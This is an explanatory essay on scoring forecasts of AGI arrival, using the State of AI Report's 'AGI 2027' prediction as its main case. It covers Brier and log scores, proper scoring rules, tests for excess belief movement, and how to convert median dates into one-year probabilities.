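A rational forecaster can't expect q to be higher or lower than p on average, because anyone who expects to raise a forecast next month should raise it now. The right-hand side therefore averages zero. In April 2026, FutureSearch's writer felt he knew which way he would next move his forecast, and took that as a reason to move it immediately.

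Hindsight makes such mistakes look more common than they are. If AGI arrives in 2028, a perfectly rational forecaster who started with a median of 2070 will have moved it earlier most of the time. The long shift in Metaculus's dates therefore doesn't prove that its forecasters were slow to update. They made a mistake only if they could have predicted the shift.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, then 50% after an impressive release, 30% after a quiet year and 60% after another release.

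| Change | Movement | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 to 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| **Whole path** | **0.22** | **0.16** | **0.24** |

This forecaster has changed their mind three times and is less certain than at the start. The movement is 0.22, but uncertainty has risen by 0.08 instead of falling by 0.22, so the excess movement is 0.22 + 0.08 = 0.30.

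A single path with this much movement is weak evidence of irrationality, because the equality holds only on average. A rational forecaster who starts at 20% has an expected movement of at most 0.16. Since movement can't be negative, it can reach 0.22 or more at most 73% of the time (0.16/0.22), a bound too loose to reject rationality. Augenblick and Rabin derive a stricter limit for a single path. From a 20% start, movement would have to exceed about 2.2 before we could reject rationality at the usual 5% level, which would take about 25 swings of 30 points each.

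The test becomes useful with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014. Movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty, and people who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others. For sports events on Betfair, a large betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal. Individual forecasters seem to change their minds somewhat too much, while a market with money at stake can largely correct for this. Excess movement can come from overreacting to new evidence or giving too little weight to prior beliefs, and underreacting leads to too little movement.

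Only one analyst has applied the test to AI, and only roughly. In March 2023 the analyst ran it on 5,335 Metaculus questions, 199 of them about AI, using the second half of each question's life. On the AI questions, the average movement was 0.0219 and the average fall in uncertainty was 0.0144, so movement was about 50% greater than it should have been. For all the questions together, the excess was about 25%. The analyst couldn't reject the hypothesis that the updates were rational, but this check was weak. It judged each question separately and then averaged the results, so it could easily miss a small tendency that ran through all the questions.

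Nobody seems to have published such a test for the arrival of AGI, or for the AI Futures Project's revisions. Median dates are unsuitable for it because the same shift in date can reflect very different changes in probability. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 45% chance by 2030 and spreads another 10% evenly over the following 15 years. The median falls about halfway through those years, in 2037 or 2038. If news raises the chance by 2030 to 51%, the median moves to before 2030. The date has moved by more than seven years, but the probability has changed by only six points, a movement of 0.0036. Headlines about dates can therefore make a small change in a forecaster's view look like a large loss of confidence.

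The test applies to the probability of arrival by a fixed year, so Metaculus's shift to later dates in 2025 has to be restated in that form. In early 2025 its forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031, which implies roughly 37.5% by 2029. A year later they gave 25% by 2029. The movement was about 0.016 and uncertainty fell by about 0.047, so this change shows no excess movement.

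A proper test would need many more such steps. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is to apply their main statistical test only when total movement is at least 3. Reaching that total would take 14 paths like the invented one above. FutureSearch's chart has almost that many people on it, but the test also assumes that the paths are independent, and these forecasters were all watching the same few companies.

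## Scoring the prediction "AGI 2027"

Nobody can score "AGI 2027", the last of the State of AI Report's nine predictions for the coming year, because it has no defined event or probability.

Lee sorted the nine predictions by how easily an outsider could grade them a year later from public information. Four are easy, since card companies publish their rules and legislatures publish their laws. Two depend on whether a company discloses an incident, such as the theft of a model. Two are hard because people could measure the result in different ways. Lee calls only "AGI 2027" impossible to grade. Lee expects that a year later some people will say AGI is already here, others will say it is still far off, and nobody will be able to prove either side wrong.

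Lee also suggests two defenses. "AGI 2027" may be more of a declaration for the report's tenth anniversary than a serious measurement, and leaving AGI undefined could be the honest option because the answer depends largely on the definition. But a forecaster who can't choose between definitions can give a probability for each, which is more honest than giving none.

According to Lee, the State of AI Report's only explanation is that AI is advancing very fast. Benaich does have evidence that it is. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of the measured work on developing models in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, though people still set the tasks and supervised. That is a steep rise, but we can't infer from it how much of the distance to AGI remains.

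### Supplying a definition and a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, the most specific in Lee's comparison, compares a system on sale with top professionals in non-physical work. Its panel could vote late, so a fairer rule for "AGI 2027" would give judges until mid-2028 to decide whether a system that met the definition was on sale by 31 December 2027.

Many readers will have understood the prediction as almost certain. A column on the Hong Kong financial news site etnet, *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」，《2026年人工智能現狀報告》揭示的地緣與商業震盪*, said the prediction was made in an extremely certain tone and told readers they were living in the last year before AGI. A reasonable estimate of the probability those readers took away is 90%, though Benaich's team may have meant a much lower one.

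A useful comparison is a forecast that gives AGI by 2027 a 10% chance. *The road to artificial general intelligence* (2025), a sponsored article from MIT Technology Review Insights, cites an expert survey that gave those odds for machines outperforming humans at every possible task. AI Futures' forecasters gave 35–65% before 2028, which falls between that forecast and the flat prediction "AGI 2027". At the far end, Marcus wrote in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* that "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)", also without giving a probability.

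### What one result would score

Suppose Dana gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving in 2027 and Emil gives it 10%. If AGI doesn't arrive, Dana's Brier score is 0.9², or 0.81, and Emil's is 0.1², or 0.01.

The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is again better. If AGI doesn't arrive, Dana, who gave that outcome 10%, scores −ln(0.1), or 2.30. Emil, who gave it 90%, scores −ln(0.9), or 0.105. If AGI does arrive, the two scores are swapped.

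| Chance given to AGI in 2027 | Brier score, no AGI | Brier score, AGI | Log score, no AGI | Log score, AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 90% (Dana) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.105 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% (Emil) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The two scores differ most for forecasters who are nearly certain. If Dana had said 99% and been wrong, her Brier score would have been about a fifth higher, but her log score would have doubled. If she had said 100%, her Brier score would have been 1 and her log score infinite, and her average log score would have stayed infinite however many later forecasts she got right.

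### Why honesty is the best policy

Suppose the true chance of AGI in 2027 is q and a forecaster announces p. With probability q, AGI arrives and the Brier score is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q, it doesn't, and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last step adds and subtracts q². The term q(1 − q) comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and the forecaster cannot change it. The term (p − q)² is the penalty for announcing the wrong probability, and it is zero only when p equals q.

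Forecasters don't know the true chance, but the same algebra works if q stands for what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 30% expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 30%. Announcing 90% to get attention raises the expected score to 0.57, and announcing 10% to sound sober raises it to 0.25. Forecasters therefore expect the best (lowest) score when they report what they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

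The log score is proper too. Its expected value, −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is lowest where its slope is zero. This happens when q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which means p = q.

Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. Suppose graders used the gap between probability and outcome without squaring it. Someone who believes 30% would expect a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42, for reporting that belief, but only 0.30 for reporting 0%. Under that rule, every forecaster does best by rounding to 0% or 100%. Hit rates have a different weakness, because forecasters can raise them by choosing safe events. The State of AI Report acknowledges this about its own predictions, saying that forecasting "nothing unusual happens would score well and say nothing".

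Proper scores can still penalize the same mistakes differently. Forecasting 99% when the true chance is 90% adds 0.0081 to the expected Brier score, the same amount as forecasting 59% when the true chance is 50%. With the log score, the penalty for the first mistake is almost nine times as large as for the second. The log score is therefore a better guide where a decision depends on the difference between unlikely and nearly impossible, but it can also penalize a forecaster heavily for a single typing error.

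### How much a single outcome can show

If 2027 ends without AGI, the evidence will favour Emil's forecast over Dana's by 9 to 1, because he gave that outcome a 90% chance and she gave it 10%. Their log scores, 0.105 for Emil and 2.30 for Dana, reflect the same ratio, since they differ by 2.20, the natural logarithm of 9.

An observer's conclusion should depend on their prior view of the two forecasts. Someone who thought them equally likely to be right should now give Emil's a 90% chance. Someone who thought Dana's four times as likely to be right, perhaps because of her earlier record, should multiply those 4 to 1 odds by the likelihood ratio of 1 to 9. That gives odds of 4 to 9, which is still a 31% chance that hers was the better estimate.

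The strength of the evidence also depends on which forecasts we compare. A year without AGI favours a forecast of 50% over one of 90% by 5 to 1, but favours 80% over 90% by only 2 to 1. It hardly separates skeptics. If Marcus's flat "no" meant 1%, a year without AGI would favour him over Emil by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1, while the arrival of AGI would favour Emil by 10 to 1.

If Dana's prediction failed, that wouldn't prove she is miscalibrated, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 90% is wrong one time in ten. That is too often for one failure to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A success wouldn't prove she is well calibrated either. If the events she calls 90% likely really happen half the time, she would still have an even chance of being right about 2027. A success would therefore be only 1.8 times as likely if she were well calibrated (0.9 against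 0.5).

A list of predictions is much better evidence. Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. If he had given each a 90% probability, his Brier score would be 0.057, which is excellent. But he graded the predictions himself, and some of the results he mentions, such as AI agents still being unreliable, are continuations of the status quo. His record is a reason to trust him on that kind of question, but it is weaker evidence that he would notice an unusual year coming.

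### Making the same claim every year

Suppose Dana and Emil repeat their forecasts every year until AGI arrives in year ten. Dana is wrong nine times and right once, so her average Brier score is (9 × 0.81 + 0.01) / 10, or 0.73. Emil's is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10, or 0.09. These averages depend on the arrival year.

| AGI arrives in | Dana's average (90% every year) | Emil's average (10% every year) |
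|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Year 2 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Year 3 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Year 5 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Year 10 | 0.73 | 0.09 |

Dana wins only if AGI arrives in the first year. If it doesn't, she and Emil are tied at the end of that year, and she falls increasingly behind after that.

People will probably remember Dana as the better forecaster, because they will talk about year ten, when Dana is right and Emil gets his worst score ever. But over the whole decade, nine results each favour Emil by 9 to 1 and one favours Dana by 9 to 1. Together they favour Emil by 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to 1.

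Dana's ten forecasts count as separate tests even if a single obstacle delays AGI for a decade and explains all nine failures. A shared cause weakened the case against AI's founders, whose forecasts all depended on the same untested assumptions, but Dana makes each new forecast after seeing the previous one fail. If she is calibrated, she has taken those failures into account, and her next 90% forecast should still come true nine times in ten. Her chance of missing twice in a row is then 1%, whatever caused the first miss, so by the end of the second year there is good reason to call her overconfident.

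It takes much longer to detect overconfidence in someone whose yearly probability is too high but modest. Suppose Emil gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year. If he is calibrated, any given year has a 90% chance of passing without AGI, so it would take 29 such years in a row before the chance of such a run fell below 5%.

### From a median date to a one-year chance

Most AGI forecasters publish a median date, and people then argue about whether AGI will arrive next year. Calculating next year's probability from a median date requires an assumption about how the probability is spread over time. The simplest is a constant yearly risk, meaning that if AGI hasn't arrived yet, its chance of arriving in the next year is always the same.

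Call that chance h. The probability that AGI still hasn't arrived after m years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself m times. If m is the median, this probability is one half, so

(1 − h)^m = 0.5, and therefore h = 1 − 0.5^(1/m)

| Median wait | Chance of arrival in the next year |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% |
| 3 years | 21% |
| 5 years | 13% |
| 10 years | 7% |
| 20 years | 3% |

A three-year median is very early by historical standards, yet someone who holds it should still put a 79% probability on next year passing without AGI. If that person instead forecasts a 90% chance of AGI next year, their expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.64. For someone with a ten-year median, the same forecast worsens it from 0.06 to 0.76. A sincere belief that AGI is close therefore doesn't justify a confident prediction for any particular year.

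The formula can also convert a yearly chance into a median wait. A yearly chance of 90% implies a median wait of less than four months, so at the start of 2027 Dana would have to give even odds of AGI before the end of April. Emil's 10% implies a median wait of 6.6 years, which ends in the second half of 2033, the same year as the Metaculus median from February 2026. His median is earlier than those in most surveys of researchers, even though he sounds skeptical next to the prediction "AGI 2027".

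MIT Technology Review Insights cites a survey figure that is easily mistaken for a one-year chance. In 2023, the researchers surveyed gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A median wait of 24 years corresponds to a yearly chance of about 3%, which adds up to 11% over the four years to 2027, very close to the 10% they gave. Their 10% therefore covered four years, three of which have nearly passed. Anyone who quotes it as the chance for 2027 alone is giving a figure about three times what those researchers implied, though many of them would presumably give a higher one today.

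The formula's assumption of constant risk holds only roughly. A forecaster who expects AI to speed up its own development will assign a lower probability to next year than the formula does, and higher probabilities to the following years. The four-year forecast used earlier to explain modes and medians is an example. Its median was about 3.6 years away, so the formula gives 18% for the first year, but the forecaster gave 10%. Conversely, someone who thinks AGI will come either during the current burst of investment or much later should assign next year a higher probability than the formula does. The best solution is to ask forecasters directly for their one-year probability.

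### The earlier predictions, scored as if they had probabilities

The State of AI Report's 69 graded predictions had no probabilities either, but we can ask what their scores would have been with some. The strict count is 33 hits, which leaves 36 partial hits and misses. If Benaich's team had given 90% to each prediction, the Brier score would be

(33 × 0.01 + 36 × 0.81) / 69 = 0.43

If the team had given 48% to each, the score would be

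(33 × 0.27 + 36 × 0.23) / 69 = 0.25

Leaving out the partial hits lowers the 90% figure to 0.34, and counting each as 0.5 lowers it to 0.30. Every version is worse than saying 50% each time.

Sixty-nine results are enough to test whether a forecaster was overconfident, which a single result can't do. A calibrated forecaster who gave each prediction a 90% chance would expect about 62 hits, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 if the events were independent. The actual count is almost 12 standard deviations lower. Many of the predictions were related, which makes the true margin smaller, but luck still couldn't explain it. If anyone read these predictions as near-certainties, they were badly wrong.

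Giving every prediction a 48% chance is calibrated only because we chose the number after counting the hits, and it doesn't distinguish likelier predictions from less likely ones. Suppose the team had given 80% to 30 predictions, 24 of which came true, and 23% to the other 39, nine of which came true. The total would still be 33 hits, but the score would fall from 0.25 to 0.17. Publishing probabilities would let the team show whether it can tell which predictions are likelier.

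Giving 48% to "AGI 2027" is probably too generous, because most of the 69 predictions were about a single paper, product, law or deal. One of the more ambitious, made in 2023, was that self-improving AI agents would beat the best results in a complex environment such as a big-budget video game, and the State of AI Report graded it a miss.

The most likely grade for "AGI 2027" may be "partial", which five of the previous year's ten predictions received. If a partial counts as 0.5, Dana's squared gap is (0.9 − 0.5)², or 0.16. Emil's is also 0.16, so we couldn't tell from the grade which of them had made the better forecast.

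### Near misses and distant ones

A yes-or-no score for 2027 treats AGI in January 2028 the same as AGI in 2060. The State of AI Report's past grades have the same problem. In 2021 the report predicted that within a year Anthropic would publish work on the level of GPT or AlphaGo and establish itself as a third pole of AGI research. It graded this a miss, but in October 2026 Benaich described the field's leaders as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The report gave the same grade to a prediction that came nowhere near coming true, that a computer-generated game would become the most-watched title on Twitch, a video-streaming site.

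The team accepts this drawback because, in its words, "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". That is true, but a grader can hold forecasters to their dates and still give credit for being close. The grader can ask for the probability that AGI arrives by the end of each of several years, then score each deadline separately.

Suppose that at the start of 2027 Dana and Emil each publish a single forecast for the next ten years, with constant yearly risks of 90% and 10% respectively. Dana's chance of AGI is 90% by the end of 2027, 99% by the end of 2028 and almost 100% after that. Emil's is 10% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2028 and 27% a year later, and it reaches 65% by the end of 2036. If AGI arrives in 2028, Dana scores 0.81 for the 2027 deadline and almost zero for the other nine, so her average is 0.08. Emil does well on the 2027 deadline but gave too low a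 chance for every later one.

| AGI arrives in | Dana, 2027 deadline only | Emil, 2027 deadline only | Dana, ten deadlines | Emil, ten deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.001 | 0.37 |
| 2028 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 2029 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 2030 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 2036 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.17 |

Scored on the 2027 deadline alone, Dana loses heavily in every row except the top one. Scored over ten deadlines, she still beats Emil if AGI arrives by the end of 2029, and after that her score gets worse with each year of delay. This seems right, because if AGI arrives in 2028, Dana's forecast of 2027 will have been a better guide to preparing for it than Emil's forecast.

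Adding up Brier scores in this way gives the ranked probability score, which is proper because each of its parts is. The log score, applied to the year of arrival, gives no credit for being close. If a forecaster puts 90% on 2027 and divides the rest equally among the next nine years, the log score is 4.5 whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2036.

A single arrival date settles all ten deadlines, so scoring them doesn't produce ten pieces of evidence. The overall score can also take a long time to settle. If 2027 passes without AGI, Dana's score for that deadline is final, but her overall score could still be good or terrible. The method doesn't work for "AGI 2027" as published, because the prediction gives no probability for 2028.

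### What scores can't settle

Precise scores can make a disputed result look more objective than it is. A *Nature* article argued that AGI already existed in early 2026. Dana's forecast would score 0.01 under that article's standard before 2027 had begun, but it could score 0.81 under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition.

Even when the definition of AGI is fixed, a forecaster still has to predict how the judges will apply it. Suppose Dana is 90% sure that a system meeting the definition will be on sale in 2027, but only 60% sure that the judges would recognise it. If they would never approve a system that fell short, she should forecast a 54% chance (0.9 × 0.6) that they vote yes. If she forecasts 90% and they vote no, we can't tell from her Brier score of 0.81 whether she misjudged AI or the judges.

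The record also has no year in which AGI arrived, so someone who had given it a 0% chance every year since the Dartmouth conference of 1956 would have a perfect Brier score. Someone who had said 10% each year would look overconfident, since the chance of 70 such years in a row without AGI is about 1 in 1,600. We can't infer much about 2027 from either result, because AI is now very different from what it was for most of those years. The forecaster who always said 0% will get an infinitely bad log score when AGI arrives, but that will be too late to help anyone choose whom to believe.

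A practical alternative is to score the same people on smaller events that resolve sooner, and Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on such intermediate milestones. These can show whether the events someone calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time, though that skill may not carry over to predicting AGI.

People who have to act on a forecast also need to consider how much harm each kind of error would do. A false alarm at 90% and a missed event at 10% both score 0.81, but one may do much more harm than the other. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage if AGI arrived in 2027. It is worth buying at any probability above 1%, so Dana and Emil should both buy it, and they don't need to work out which of them is better calibrated. If the precaution cost $300 million, it would be worth buying at 90% but not at 10%, so the decision would depend on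 whose forecast they trusted.

Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001, which governments plan for even if they think such events unlikely. They suggest deciding in advance which observable events should make planners reconsider a later date, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks on its own, or doing more than half of AI research. They also point out that an official can't tell from a bare probability, such as 20%, whether a particular policy would change it. Forecasts of what would happen with and without the policy would be more useful.

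The case for precautions is not a reason to exaggerate the probability. If the $10 million precaution is worth buying at 10%, a forecaster who believes 10% can say so and still recommend it. Announcing 90% would also persuade people to buy the $300 million precaution, which would prevent only $100 million of damage on average by the forecaster's real estimate.
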